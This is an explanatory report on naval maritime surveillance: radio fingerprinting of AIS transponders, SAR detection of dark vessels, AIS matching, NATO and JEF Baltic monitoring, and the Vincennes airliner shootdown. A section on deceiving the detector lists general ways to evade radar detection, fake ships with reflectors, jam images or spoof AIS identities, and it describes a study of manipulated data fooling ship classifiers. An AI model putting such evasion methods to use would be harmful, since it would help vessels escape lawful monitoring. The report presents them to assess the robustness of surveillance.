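The network might have learned to recognize ships by the content of their messages rather than by their transmitter hardware. The excerpt contains each ship's position and course, and the team found that these message bits alone identified the right enrolled ship 61% of the time. They therefore retrained the network separately on two shorter excerpts of equal length, one with position and course and one without. The AUROC was 0.891 with them and 0.873 without, so message content accounts for only a small part of the result.

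The team chose an alarm threshold that gave 5% false alarms in the first session. Ten days later, the same threshold gave 20.9% because genuine ships' scores had risen, although they were still lower than those of unknown ships.

To fix this, the software reset the threshold using the first quarter of the enrolled ships' new bursts, which arrived within five hours. It chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of those trials caused an alarm. On the remaining traffic, the new threshold gave a false alarm rate of 5.3% and caught 88.8% of the trials from unknown ships. The method needs no examples of forgeries, but it controls the false alarm rate only roughly. When the team trained the same network five times from different random starting points, the rate ranged from 3.0% to 9.2%.

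Even a 5.3% false alarm rate is high for a watchkeeper. The recordings contained enough traffic for about 45 trials an hour, so if all of it had been genuine, the system would have raised more than two false alarms an hour. At the earlier base rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 1 alarm in 61 would be real. A threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would improve that to about 1 in 17, but it would catch only 64% of the forgers' trials. The 64% is a best case because the team set the threshold using the test data.

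An unknown transmitter may also belong to an honest visitor. Twenty of the 32 unknown ships had never appeared in the first session, and most of them were presumably honest. If a newcomer broadcasts a new MMSI, the sensible response is to enrol it. The alarm suggests forgery only when an unknown transmitter uses the MMSI of an enrolled ship.

The misses were concentrated in a few ships. Of the 31 unknown ships with enough traffic to score individually, 27 had an AUROC of at least 0.9, while the two worst had 0.58 and 0.64. Two of the four hardest to detect had also been the hardest in separate recordings from a day earlier, so their transmitters probably resemble those of enrolled ships.

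### When one enrolled ship poses as another

The test described so far checks only whether a signal comes from any enrolled ship. It cannot detect an enrolled ship that uses another enrolled ship's MMSI, because its transmitter is also enrolled. The AUROC for this kind of forgery was 0.500, the same as guessing.

To catch an enrolled ship that claims another ship's identity, the software measures the distance only to stored bursts from the ship named in the message. This test had an AUROC of 0.991. It is easier than detecting unknown ships. An enrolled impostor's burst was typically 2.89 times as far from the claimed ship's stored bursts as a genuine burst was, whereas an unknown ship's burst was only 1.36 times as far from the nearest enrolled bursts.

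The team simulated the forgeries by scoring real recordings against the wrong ship. They also tested a worst case in which the forger impersonates the enrolled ship whose signal is most like its own. A real forger would need access to the network and the stored data to do this.

| Transmitter | Claimed identity | AUROC, unknown-transmitter test | AUROC, identity test | Trials caught by identity test |
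|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled ship | Another enrolled ship, at random | 0.500 | 0.991 | 98.4% |
| Enrolled ship | The one it most resembles | 0.500 | 0.984 | 93.5% |
| Unknown ship | An enrolled ship, at random | 0.956 | 0.989 | 97.9% |
| Unknown ship | The one it most resembles | 0.956 | 0.944 | 58.0% |

The identity test had a false-alarm rate of 4.9% at the threshold used for the last column. It performs poorly in the bottom row, where the unknown-transmitter test works better, so Abdul Razak and colleagues recommend running both, though they did not measure the two together. If the two tests' false alarms rarely coincide, the combined false-alarm rate would be close to 10%.

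### The guarantee that failed

A theorem from earlier work by one of the team limits how often the running sum should raise a false alarm. With the settings used here, the average number of genuine bursts between false alarms should be at least e^(0.87h), where h is the threshold. For a threshold of 11.4, that is about 21,000 bursts, or between 12 and 58 hours of one ship's transmissions. When the team ran the detector continuously on enrolled ships after ten days, they measured about 108 bursts between false alarms, or 4 to 18 minutes.

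Raising the threshold to 38.7, close to the refreshed values, hardly helped. At that threshold the theorem guarantees more than 10^14 bursts, which would take a ship over six million years to send, but the team measured about 433.

The theorem assumes that genuine bursts in use look like the genuine bursts used for calibration, and that each burst is independent of the one before. If the first assumption is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of −ln p is then 1, and the running sum changes by an average of ln(0.095) + 1, or about −1.35, per burst. Because the sum tends to fall, a false alarm needs a run of genuine bursts with unusually low p to raise it to the threshold. If the second assumption is also true, each extra unit of threshold makes such a run about 2.4 times rarer, which is why the guaranteed figures grow so fast.

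The first assumption held only within the original recording session. The average change in that session was −1.352, almost exactly as predicted, but 91% of the test bursts came within a minute of a training burst from the same ship. After ten days the average change was −0.74, only about half as large. Ageing hardware does not explain most of this shift, because the average of −ln p was already 1.48 for bursts recorded at least half an hour after enrolment, compared with 1.61 after ten days.

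This drift can't explain the whole failure. If bursts were still independent and −ln p had a higher average, 1.61, but the same shape of distribution, the same calculation would give a minimum of about 50 bursts at the lower threshold, which is consistent with the 108 measured. At the higher threshold, the minimum would still be about 650,000, far more than 433.

The second assumption must therefore have failed too. Successive bursts from a ship travel along nearly the same path and come from hardware at nearly the same temperature, so a strange burst is likely to be followed by others. Some ships also drifted further than others, and the worst enrolled ship outscored unknown ships in about a quarter of comparisons. If a genuine ship's sum climbs steadily for a while, a higher threshold only delays the alarm. Multiplying the threshold by 3.4 made false alarms only four times rarer, which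 fits this pattern.

Abdul Razak and colleagues treat the theorem as a reference point and set the threshold from data instead. They also suggest that an operator can monitor the average change in g on genuine traffic, without needing any forgeries. When it rises above −1.35, the calibration no longer fits.

### Why earlier fingerprints often failed overnight

Earlier studies often reported near-perfect accuracy that fell sharply when the radios were tested on another day. Restuccia, Belgiovine and colleagues (2019), in *DeepRadioID*, trained a network to tell five radios apart. Five minutes later it identified each radio correctly 97 to 99% of the time, but after seven days it did so only 54 to 80% of the time. *Wireless Fingerprinting via Deep Learning* (2020) reports a larger fall with simulated WiFi conditions, from 98% on the same day to 5.8% on another.

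The usual explanation was that the networks had learned to recognize the signal's path rather than the transmitter. Radio waves reach a receiver both directly and by reflection from walls and other objects, and the mixture changes when anything moves. *WiSig* (2021) partly supports this explanation. Correcting the signals for the path reduced the loss of accuracy when the networks were tested on a different day, but did not eliminate it.

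AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, found that switching radios off and on between training and testing also lowers accuracy. They connected six programmable radios, one at a time, to a receiver by cable, which eliminated reflections. Accuracy was still only about 0.5 when they restarted the radios, but close to 1 when they left them running for three days. They suspect that restarting the radios' software changes some internal settings. Over a real wireless link, turning the signal into images that average out noise raised accuracy to about 0.85.

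More varied training data also helps. *Deep Complex Networks for Protocol-Agnostic Radio Frequency Device Fingerprinting in the Wild* (Agadakos, Agadakos and colleagues, 2019) used recordings made by an outside team over as many as 13 days, and identified WiFi devices 72% of the time and aircraft transponders 100%. *Hamiltonian-Inspired Attention Mechanism for Scalable RF Transmitter Fingerprinting* (2026) reports 88 to 94% accuracy about a week after training, with six transmitters and signals from 12 receivers.

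In Istanbul, the same networks scored 0.967 on the first session and 0.956 after ten days, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which mostly measured how often a system identified the right device from a short piece of signal. Combining 50 bursts makes the task easier. The ships' movement may also have helped, because the networks learned each transmitter from many positions.

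### DARPA's radio programme and the US Navy

Much of the American research came out of Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems (RFMLS), a programme that DARPA (2017), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in August 2017. DARPA's *RFMLS*, the programme's official page, lists four tasks: recognising transmitters by their fingerprints, making a transmitter's fingerprint more distinctive by adjusting its signal, finding important signals in a wide band of frequencies, and tuning a receiver to find more of them. DARPA also supplied recordings of 500 WiFi devices and 500 aircraft transponders, which Restuccia and colleagues used.

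Not all of this work transfers to ships. To handle changing conditions, Restuccia's system has the receiver calculate a small correction and send it to the transmitter, which applies it to make its fingerprint clearer. That could help a navy authenticate its own radios, but a smuggler would have no reason to apply the correction.

The US Navy was involved from early on, and one of its laboratories wrote open-source software to support the programme, according to Miller's *NSWC Crane contributes first open source project* (2020). For its ships, however, the Navy took up the work on signal detection. The contractor Expedition Technology had built a detector that finds and classifies important or unusual signals across a wide band, and the early results persuaded the Navy to support the later phases. In 2023 the Navy's information warfare centre in San Diego hired the company to build the detector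 into shipboard systems, according to Global Military Communications' *Expedition Technology wins Navy contract to improve radio frequency spectral awareness capability* (2023).

Federal Compass' *Navy Award*, a procurement record, lists the contract under the name Sea Otter, with a maximum value of $3.7 million and an expected end date of May 2027. The company's announcement describes operational use as a goal, but contains no test results and does not mention recognising individual ships. It is not publicly known whether any warship now relies on the detector.

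### What a navy would still have to test

The Istanbul study used one receiver in one place, but a navy would want to enrol a ship in one port and recognise it months later from a warship, an aircraft or a satellite. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026) notes that changing the receiver is particularly difficult because each receiver adds its own distortions. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) describes a method that keeps accuracy above 90% on a new receiver, but this was in simulation, with a signal 24 decibels above the noise. By a rough estimate, the median signal in Istanbul was 3.7 decibels above the noise. The method also requires both receivers to record the same transmitter first. A navy would need to repeat the Istanbul test with several receivers and, given what AlHazbi and colleagues found, restart them and the transponders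 in between.

The list of enrolled ships would have to be much longer to cover coastal traffic, which can include tens of thousands of ships. The AUROC for detecting unknown transmitters fell from 0.992 with 10 ships enrolled to 0.973 with 20 and 0.956 with all 35, because each added ship is one more that an unknown one might resemble. A longer list should affect the identity test less, because that test compares a signal with only one ship's record.

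The study did not test whether someone could copy a ship's radio fingerprint. A capable opponent could record a ship's transmissions and replay them, or shape a signal to imitate the flaws of its transmitter, and researchers have demonstrated such attacks on other fingerprinting systems. A fair test would give skilled attackers the equipment and time to attempt both.

The study also left out the case where a forger and the real ship transmit under the same MMSI at the same time. The real ship's bursts would then repeatedly lower the sum. If an unknown transmitter and the ship alternated bursts, the sum would rise by only about 0.74 per burst, based on the averages above, so an alarm would take around 50 bursts instead of 16 or 17.

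Enrolment is also vulnerable to forgery, because the only evidence of which ship sent a burst was the MMSI inside it. If a forger is already transmitting when the navy enrols ships, the system will record the forger's transmitter as genuine. A forger who is active during a threshold refresh will push the threshold up and make later forgeries harder to catch. Abdul Razak and colleagues suggest using ships whose identity someone has confirmed by eye or through a port authority. A navy would also need a procedure for legitimate transponder replacements, which would otherwise make a ship look like an impostor.

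Thirty hours of test traffic is too little to measure the low false alarm rates that a watch would need. Each enrolled ship contributed between 4 and 36 trials, so the 1% setting is based on about five false alarms in total. Recordings over several months and seasons would give a more reliable figure and show how often an operator has to refresh the threshold. A navy needs another sensor, often a radar satellite, to catch lies that a fingerprint cannot detect, such as a real ship giving a false position.

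## Finding ships without transponder signals in satellite radar images

A radio fingerprint doesn't help when a ship stops transmitting, but a radar satellite can still find the ship because it sends its own signal and records the echo. Software can now search the radar images automatically and compare the results with AIS transponder signals. It finds large ships in open water reliably but does much worse with small boats and near the coast. The comparison produces a list of dark vessels, which appear in the radar images but not in AIS, many of them for innocent reasons.

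### How a ship appears in a radar image

A SAR satellite sends more than a thousand radar pulses a second down to the sea at an angle, off to one side of its path. Smooth water reflects most of each pulse away from the satellite, like a mirror, so it looks dark in the image. A ship's hull, deck and superstructure form corners that reflect the pulse straight back, so the ship looks bright. The satellite combines the echoes it receives along a stretch of its orbit, which makes the image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna.

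Sentinel-1's wide-area images have a resolution of about 20 metres, so a fishing boat appears as only a few bright pixels. The satellite sends vertically polarised waves and records both the vertical and horizontal components of the echo. Detectors mostly use the horizontal component because ships return much more of it than the sea does.

A ship's chance of being detected depends mainly on its size. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, searched five years of Sentinel-1 images of the world's coastal waters. Their detector found more than 95% of ships over 50 metres long and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but the rate fell steeply for shorter ships. They measured these rates on ships broadcasting AIS, whose positions were known. Ships of the same length that are not broadcasting may be harder to detect if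 more of them are made of wood or fibreglass.

### Picking ships out of sea clutter

The standard detector compares each pixel with the water around it. It flags a pixel if

x > μ + nσ

where x is the pixel's brightness, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the surrounding water, and n sets how unusual a pixel has to be. Suppose the water has an average brightness of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and n is 14. The threshold is then 52, and a boat with a brightness of 80 stands out. If wind doubles both figures for the water, the threshold rises to 104 and the detector misses the same boat. Engineers call this a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, because the threshold moves with the sea state to keep the share of water pixels above it roughly steady.

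The threshold has to be very high because the images are so large. A typical one has about 717 million pixels, so a detector that wrongly flagged one water pixel in a million would still produce some 700 false detections per image. Paolo and colleagues used values of n between 14 and 24. They had to change it several times because the statistics of Sentinel-1 images differed between the two satellites and changed over the years. With a fixed n, the detector's sensitivity would have changed as well.

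A neural network then classified a small square of the image around each detection as containing a real object or not, and estimated the object's length. About 97.5% of its classifications were correct on the test set, and its typical length error was 22 metres.

False detections are hard to count because there is no record of where ships were absent. Paolo and colleagues therefore looked at waters far from shore with very little AIS traffic, off countries where AIS use and reception are relatively good. They found 5.4 detections without AIS per 10,000 square kilometres. Some of these were probably real ships, so the figure is an upper limit on the rate of false detections. At that rate, an area the size of the Baltic would have at most about 200 false detections in each complete set of images.

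### Why a moving ship appears in the wrong place

SAR processing treats everything in the scene as stationary. It calculates an object's position along the satellite's flight path from the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when the distance between satellite and object is changing. A stationary object's echo has no shift when the object is directly abeam of the satellite. If the object is a distance x further along the flight path, the satellite approaches it at about Vx/R, where V is the satellite's speed and R is the distance to the object.

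A ship that moves towards the radar at speed v adds a Doppler shift of its own. The software interprets this as a difference in position and puts the ship where a stationary object would have the same shift. Setting Vx/R equal to v gives the error:

x = Rv / V = 800,000 m × 5 m/s ÷ 7,500 m/s ≈ 533 m

At a range of 800 kilometres, a ship moving towards the radar at 5 metres per second, or just under 10 knots, appears about 530 metres from its true position. The shift is in the satellite's direction of flight, or in the opposite direction if the ship is moving away from the radar. Motion along the flight path mainly blurs the ship instead, as Geoawesomeness' *Moving objects and their displacement in SAR images* explains.

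If a ship is broadcasting its speed and course, the matching software can use them to calculate the shift. A dark vessel broadcasts neither, so the software needs a speed estimated from the radar data. *Wake-Independent Velocity Estimation and Motion Compensation for SAR Moving Target* describes a method that, in simulations, estimated speed towards the radar to within about 0.1 metres per second. That accuracy would reduce the position error in the example to about 11 metres. Azcueta, Gierull and colleagues (2026), in *Along-Track Interferometry with Sentinel-1C/D*, propose measuring the speed by comparing two radar observations made a moment apart.

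Radar images also displace moving cars. A car on a coastal motorway can appear in the water, more than a kilometre from the road, where a detector may mistake it for a boat. Paolo and colleagues calculated where fast traffic would appear in each image and discarded the detections there, which were about 1% of the total.

### Matching detections to AIS

To decide which detections are dark vessels, software has to account for every ship that was broadcasting. This is difficult because AIS positions are rarely recorded at the moment the image is taken. Transponders broadcast at least every three minutes, but satellites miss many of the messages, so the position closest in time to the image may be hours old.

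Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, built a widely used method for estimating where a ship was when a radar image was taken. They used a year of AIS data, about 10 billion positions, to map where ships tend to be a given time after a known position. For example, they took every case of a tug travelling at 10 knots and recorded where it was ten minutes later. They made 1,296 of these maps, covering six types of vessel, six speeds and 36 time intervals before or after the image. For most ships, the software combines a map based on the last position before the image with one based on the first position after it.

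The result is a probability density, p, for the ship being at the place of the detection. The software should accept the match if

p × q > d × q + f

Here q is the chance that the radar detects a ship of that size, and d and f are the numbers of dark vessels and false detections per square kilometre. The left side represents the possibility that the detection is the known ship, and the right side the possibility that it is a dark vessel or a false detection. The more dark vessels there are in an area, the stronger the evidence for a match has to be.

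The team applied the method to 24 radar images of fishing grounds in the Indian and Pacific Oceans. Of 493 detections, 391 matched a broadcasting ship and 102 did not. Only nine matches, about 2%, were ambiguous. But these were open waters with few ships, and a busy strait would produce many more ambiguous matches.

A ship that was travelling at 10 knots when it last broadcast six hours ago could now be anywhere in a circle of about 39,000 square kilometres. If every point in that circle were equally likely, the probability p of the ship being in any given square kilometre would be about 0.000026, almost exactly the threshold that Kroodsma and colleagues used. After a gap that long, small details of the method may determine whether software labels a detection as a known ship or a dark vessel.

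The software matches AIS broadcasts to radar echoes by accepting the highest-scoring pair first, removing both from the list and repeating. One mistake can therefore cause another. If the software assigns ship A's broadcast to ship B's echo, it may then assign B's broadcast to A's echo or label one of the ships dark. The 530-metre displacement makes such swaps more likely when ships sail close together. To reduce the problem, Paolo and colleagues compared the length in each ship's AIS record with the length in the image, but with a 22-metre error, ships of similar length are still easy to confuse.

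Paolo and colleagues found no public AIS track for 72 to 76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21 to 30% of other vessels. Most of the untracked non-fishing vessels, such as cargo ships and tankers, were in parts of Asia where satellites receive AIS poorly, so many of these ships may have been broadcasting normally. Fishing vessels are exempt from the international rule that requires AIS, although some countries require them to use it.

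**False detections.** Rocks and waves have no transponders, so nearly all radar echoes mistaken for ships are counted as dark vessels. If 2% of all detections are false and 20% match no broadcast, then about 10% of the supposed dark vessels are not ships.

### Platforms, rocks and ghosts

Oil platforms and wind turbines look much like ships in these images. The usual way to remove them is to combine several months of images of the same place by taking the median value of each pixel. Ships come and go, so they disappear from the combined image, and whatever remains is probably fixed. This also removes ships that stay at anchor for a long time, which may be the ones a navy wants to find.

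Very bright objects can produce a "ghost", a fainter copy a few kilometres away along the satellite's track. Paolo and colleagues found about 120,000 probable ghosts among 23.1 million detections by looking for pairs at the expected spacing. Sea ice also reflects radar strongly, so they left out icy areas, including the northern Baltic in winter. They also excluded everything within a kilometre of the shore, because maps of the coastline are inexact and rocks are common. These choices suit a map of world fishing, but a navy guarding a harbour or a cable's landing point cannot leave out the coast.

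### The xView3 challenge

The largest public test of ship detectors for SAR was the xView3 challenge, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks fishing vessels, ran from August to November 2021. It had over 2,000 competitors. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the data and the results.

The organisers supplied 991 Sentinel-1 images with 243,018 labelled objects. The labels came from a program that matched CFAR detections to AIS and from trained people who examined 437 of the images by eye. A vessel label had high confidence if both sources agreed, and usually medium confidence if only one identified the object as a vessel. Only 20% of the vessel labels had high confidence, so some of the competitors' apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

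Each entry received five scores. Four were F1 scores: for finding all man-made objects, for finding those within two kilometres of the shore, for telling vessels from fixed structures, and for telling fishing vessels from others. The fifth measured the accuracy of length estimates. The total was

total = all objects × (1 + near shore + vessel type + fishing + length) / 5

Each entry also had to process a full image in under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. The organisers judged the final entries on 237 images they had withheld.

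| Task | Winner | Organisers' simple reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding all objects | 0.770 | 0.430 |
| Finding objects within 2 km of shore | 0.531 | 0.129 |
| Vessel or fixed structure | 0.939 | 0.689 |
| Fishing vessel or not | 0.843 | 0.395 |
| Length | 0.697 | not attempted |
| Total | 0.618 | 0.190 |

The near-shore result, an F1 score of 0.53, was by far the weakest. A model with that score could, for example, find 53 of 100 real objects and report 47 others that were not there. The other entries in the top five scored lower, between 0.42 and 0.48.

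Ships are hard to detect near the coast because echoes bounce between land, piers and ships, and rocks look like boats. The contest's design probably also contributed to the poor results there. Only an automatic detector had labelled the 554 training images, and it was poor at finding vessels near the shore, so competitors had few good examples to learn from. The scoring formula also gave them little reason to work on the problem. Raising the winner's near-shore score by 0.1 would have added 0.015 to its total, while the same improvement in finding all objects would have added 0.08. No competitor developed a method specifically for the shoreline.

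The test was also easier than using the model in a new sea, because the final images came from the Adriatic, the Gulf of Guinea, Iceland and Norway, and the training images covered all four. *Dark VesselNet* (Sharma, 2026) recommends keeping whole regions or periods out of the training data, since nearby images share the same traffic and sea conditions. The Baltic was not among the regions, so a navy would have to test the winning model there before using it.

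### Comparing images on board a satellite

Satellites normally send whole images to the ground for analysis, which can take hours or days. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment in which a small satellite, CogniSAT-6, did part of this work in orbit. It found ships, compared them with the ships in an earlier image and sent down only the positions and sizes of those that had changed. CogniSAT-6 has an optical camera, which, unlike SAR, cannot see through cloud. But the comparison uses only positions and sizes, so it could in principle work with radar detections too.

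The satellite takes two radar images of the same port, usually two or three days apart. A neural network marks the ships in each image, and the software ignores those under 60 metres. It then pairs ships between the two images to minimise the total difference in position and size. Next it estimates how far the second image is offset from the first, and rejects pairs that don't fit this offset or whose sizes differ by more than 20%. It treats each remaining pair as one ship that has not moved.

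The team tested the method on the ground with 14 images containing 999 vessel data points, and in orbit with 6 images containing 242. In a pair of images of Dakar, it found 8 of the 10 matches that AIS confirmed. It also paired two detections without AIS, one in each image, which the team describes as tracking a dark vessel. The detections were similar in size and position, but without AIS or a closer look, nobody can be sure that they were the same ship.

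The team's main measure counts a match as valid even if AIS shows two different ships, as long as they are similar in size and position. By that measure, precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, was at least 0.8. When the team required the same ship in both images, precision fell as low as 0.33 for one pair of images. In a crowded anchorage, one tanker could replace another of the same size and the comparison would show no change.

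At Port Said, cloud hid most of the ships, and the software found 9 of 30 confirmed matches. At first it had found none, because an error in the images' positions led it to compare the wrong areas. Castro Traba and colleagues got the published result by switching off the step that limits the comparison to the area both images share.

The in-orbit test shows that the software can run on a small satellite, but gives little evidence of how often it works. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 44 to 97%. Even that range assumes that each ship is an independent trial, but ships in the same image share the same cloud and position errors. The six images form only three pairs, and even if all three had succeeded, the result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a method that works only 37% of the time.

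### From a bright spot to a hostile ship

Reports about dark vessels often conflate four claims: that there is an object, that it is a vessel, that it has no AIS signal, and that it is doing something illegal or hostile. Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it. Sharma separates these claims and argues that software for detecting dark vessels should only help analysts decide what to review.

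| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| There is an object | An echo well above the surrounding water, after checks for ghosts and image faults | Waves, ice, ghosts, cars |
| It is a vessel | No fixed structure on charts or in earlier images; a plausible shape and length; if possible, an optical image | Platforms, turbines, rocks |
| It has no AIS | A search of all broadcasts around that time, corrected for the ship's motion, and proof that receivers were picking up other ships nearby | Late or lost messages, swapped matches |
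| It is illegal or hostile | The ship's identity, what it did, and the law that applies to it | Exempt vessels, broken transponders, bad weather |

Kroodsma and colleagues concluded that all the dark vessels they detected in the Indian Ocean could plausibly have belonged to the fishing fleets of Taiwan and the Seychelles. At the time, Taiwan did not require its fishing vessels to carry AIS, and the team knew of no such rule in the Seychelles. Most of these ships were therefore probably not breaking the law by failing to broadcast.

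Some researchers include intent in the definition of a dark vessel. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) describes dark vessels as ships that purposefully disable their transponders, but a radar image cannot show whether a ship has done so. An analyst who reads the term this way may assume an intention that nobody has established.

A ship can drag its anchor across a cable while broadcasting its true position on AIS, so a signal doesn't show that a ship is harmless. After a cable breaks, it can be hard to establish who was responsible. ACLED's *Russia’s shadow fleet presents sustained hybrid war threat* calls attribution to individual vessels the central problem in dealing with the shadow fleet, the ageing tankers that Russia uses to avoid sanctions. Finnish special forces boarded the cargo ship Fitburg in the Gulf of Finland on New Year's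 Eve 2025. Boarding a ship can provide evidence that a satellite cannot, such as the state of the anchor, the ship's logs and the crew's account.

Sharma recommends that every alert include the time of the image, the detector's score, the AIS candidates and their distances, whether an optical image is available, and the model version. An analyst could then see which of the four claims the evidence supports. Sharma has so far tested only whether the parts of the software run correctly, not how well it finds dark vessels.

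### Deceiving the detector

None of these studies tested a detector against a crew trying to hide from radar, but their results suggest several ways to hide. A captain could stay within a kilometre of the shore, anchor among wind turbines or sail close to another ship, since detection rates fall when vessels are less than a kilometre apart. Small wooden and fibreglass boats are already hard to see. A navy could also create false ships with radar reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that return a strong echo, or transmit on the satellite's frequency to spoil part of the image.

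Making a large ship appear to be a different length, or stopping it from reflecting radar at all, is much harder than making it look like an ordinary ship. A naval auxiliary with the size and outline of a merchant ship would produce a similar echo, and the detector would correctly report a vessel without revealing its purpose.

False AIS data can cause two kinds of error in the matching step. A false position, like that of the tanker in the Baltic example, gets a ship listed as a dark vessel, which at least attracts attention. If a ship instead broadcasts its correct position under a false name, its echo has a match and the ship is left off the list. Comparing the ship's size in the image with that of the ship it claims to be may expose the lie if the two differ greatly. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* proposes estimating a ship's type and tonnage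 from the image for this purpose. If the sizes agree, a navy needs other evidence, such as the radio fingerprint described in the previous section.

Rowe (2023), in *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence*, tested how manipulated data affect models that classify ships by their movements. The US Naval Postgraduate School study used AIS records from American coastal waters and no imagery. Rowe's team described each ship's track with ten features, such as its movement between reports and its width-to-length ratio. They trained eight kinds of model to predict the type of ship, then altered the data by increasing amounts.

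Accuracy dropped sharply for a logistic neural network and for naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each feature as independent evidence. Naive Bayes did 70% worse with a change of −1 than with a change of +1. A random forest's accuracy, however, fell only from 100% to 99.7% at worst. Rowe suggests running several models on the same data and treating frequent disagreement as a sign of manipulation, since it is difficult to fool all of them in the same way.

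The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. An accuracy of 100% on real ship data is suspiciously high, and may mean that the random forest was trained on the test tracks. Military ships were among the hardest to classify, and the data contained few of them. The team also altered the data in regular steps, whereas an opponent would look for the most effective change. Rowe found no major vulnerabilities, and argued that very large changes would be obvious to anyone who inspected the data. Several models will also give the same wrong answer if they all receive the same convincing false identity.

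### Nordic Warden and NATO's Baltic monitoring

Nordic Warden, a British-led system that ranks ships by the risk they pose to cables and pipelines, shows how a coalition uses such information. The Joint Expeditionary Force first ran it for about four weeks from 3 June 2024. In the first week, the force's members sent ships and aircraft to look at "Vessels of Interest", whose past or present behaviour seemed to need investigation (Joint Expeditionary Force, *NORDIC WARDEN enhances protection of critical undersea infrastructure*, 2024). Staff from all ten of the force's member countries now run the system from a headquarters at Northwood, near London.

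The system uses a list of known ships as well as unusual behaviour. The UK Ministry of Defence said that staff had entered known shadow-fleet ships in advance so that they could follow them closely near important areas. *British-led force to use AI in tracking Russia's shadow fleet* (Ruitenberg, 2025) reports that the fleet included an estimated 591 oil tankers in April 2024. The list works while a ship broadcasts its real identity. If the ship goes silent or changes its name, somebody has to find it again by radar, camera or aircraft. The ministry mentioned "a range of sources" besides AIS, but did not say whether they include satellite radar.

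NATO runs its own surveillance in the same waters. It wants to be able to monitor traffic near cables and other seabed infrastructure, according to *NATO trials naval drones in Baltic Sea demo* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025). In June 2025 it used four uncrewed Saildrone vessels in the Gulf of Finland and the western Baltic. gCaptain reported that they tracked hundreds of ships a day, including shadow-fleet vessels, and found the ships playing the enemy in an exercise. In November 2026 the ten countries of the Joint Expeditionary Force signed an agreement to deepen their cooperation on joint naval planning, uncrewed systems and protection against hybrid threats, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *JEF countries sign agreement on deepened naval cooperation* (2026).

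Neither organisation appears to have published a miss rate or a false alarm rate. The British defence secretary, John Healey, said that Nordic Warden made it possible to monitor large areas with few resources, which describes its purpose rather than its accuracy. The miss rate would be hard to measure even with full access to the system, because the events it is meant to prevent are so rare. Ruitenberg lists three cases of suspected anchor damage in the Baltic in 2023 and 2024. False alarms are easier to count, because the crew of a ship or aircraft sent to inspect a Vessel of Interest can record what they find. The share of inspected vessels that proved harmless would show how far commanders can rely on the next warning.

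## Misread air tracks: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy fighter. Machine learning played no part in either accident, but they are relevant because both crews acted on a picture that computers had assembled from several sensors, and official investigators later worked out how the errors happened. Machine-learning tools feed pictures of the same kind, and navies usually rely on a person to catch the tools' mistakes.

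### How a combat system builds a track

Both ships used Aegis, a combat system that combines sensor data and controls the ship's weapons. Its radar measures an aircraft's distance, direction and height. After each detection, the software predicts the aircraft's next position. If a new detection is close enough to that prediction, the software adds it to the aircraft's track.

Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. In 1988, a Mode II reply indicated a military aircraft, while civilian and military aircraft both used Mode III. Data links add the tracks of other ships and aircraft. On Link 16, the network that American forces use today, friendly aircraft also report their own positions automatically, as Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains.

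The software merges these reports into one track if they agree closely enough, much as it pairs radar echoes with AIS broadcasts at sea. It gives the track a number so that everyone can refer to the same aircraft. This can go wrong in several ways:

- Two ships measure an aircraft's position slightly differently and the software treats it as two aircraft. A friendly jet may then appear a second time as an unknown.
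- The radar loses an aircraft and the software drops the track. When the aircraft reappears, it may have a new number and no identity.
- Two ships have numbered the same aircraft separately. The software keeps one number and can give the other to a different aircraft, so anyone still using the old number gets correct information about the wrong object.
- An IFF reply from one aircraft ends up attached to another.

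### Vincennes: a climbing airliner reported as a diving fighter

The main source on Vincennes is the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. On the morning of 3 July, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

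The airliner, an Airbus A300, transmitted only a civilian Mode III code, but the ship's identification operator saw a Mode II reply that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and announced a possible F-14. The operator's display showed replies from a selected area that did not follow the aircraft, and for almost 90 seconds that area stayed near Bandar Abbas while the Airbus flew away. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, because unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals further than normal. The main Aegis computer, which matched replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode II reply from the Airbus.

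A sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight. *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), blames the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's 27-minute delay. The ship broadcast repeated warnings, mostly on a military frequency. Some addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", and an airline pilot is unlikely to have thought those were meant for him.

The ship's data tapes show what the radar was measuring in the meantime.

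| Time (UTC) | Distance, nautical miles | Recorded altitude, feet | Aboard Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification operator reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer calls out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft); the captain raises a hand to acknowledge it |
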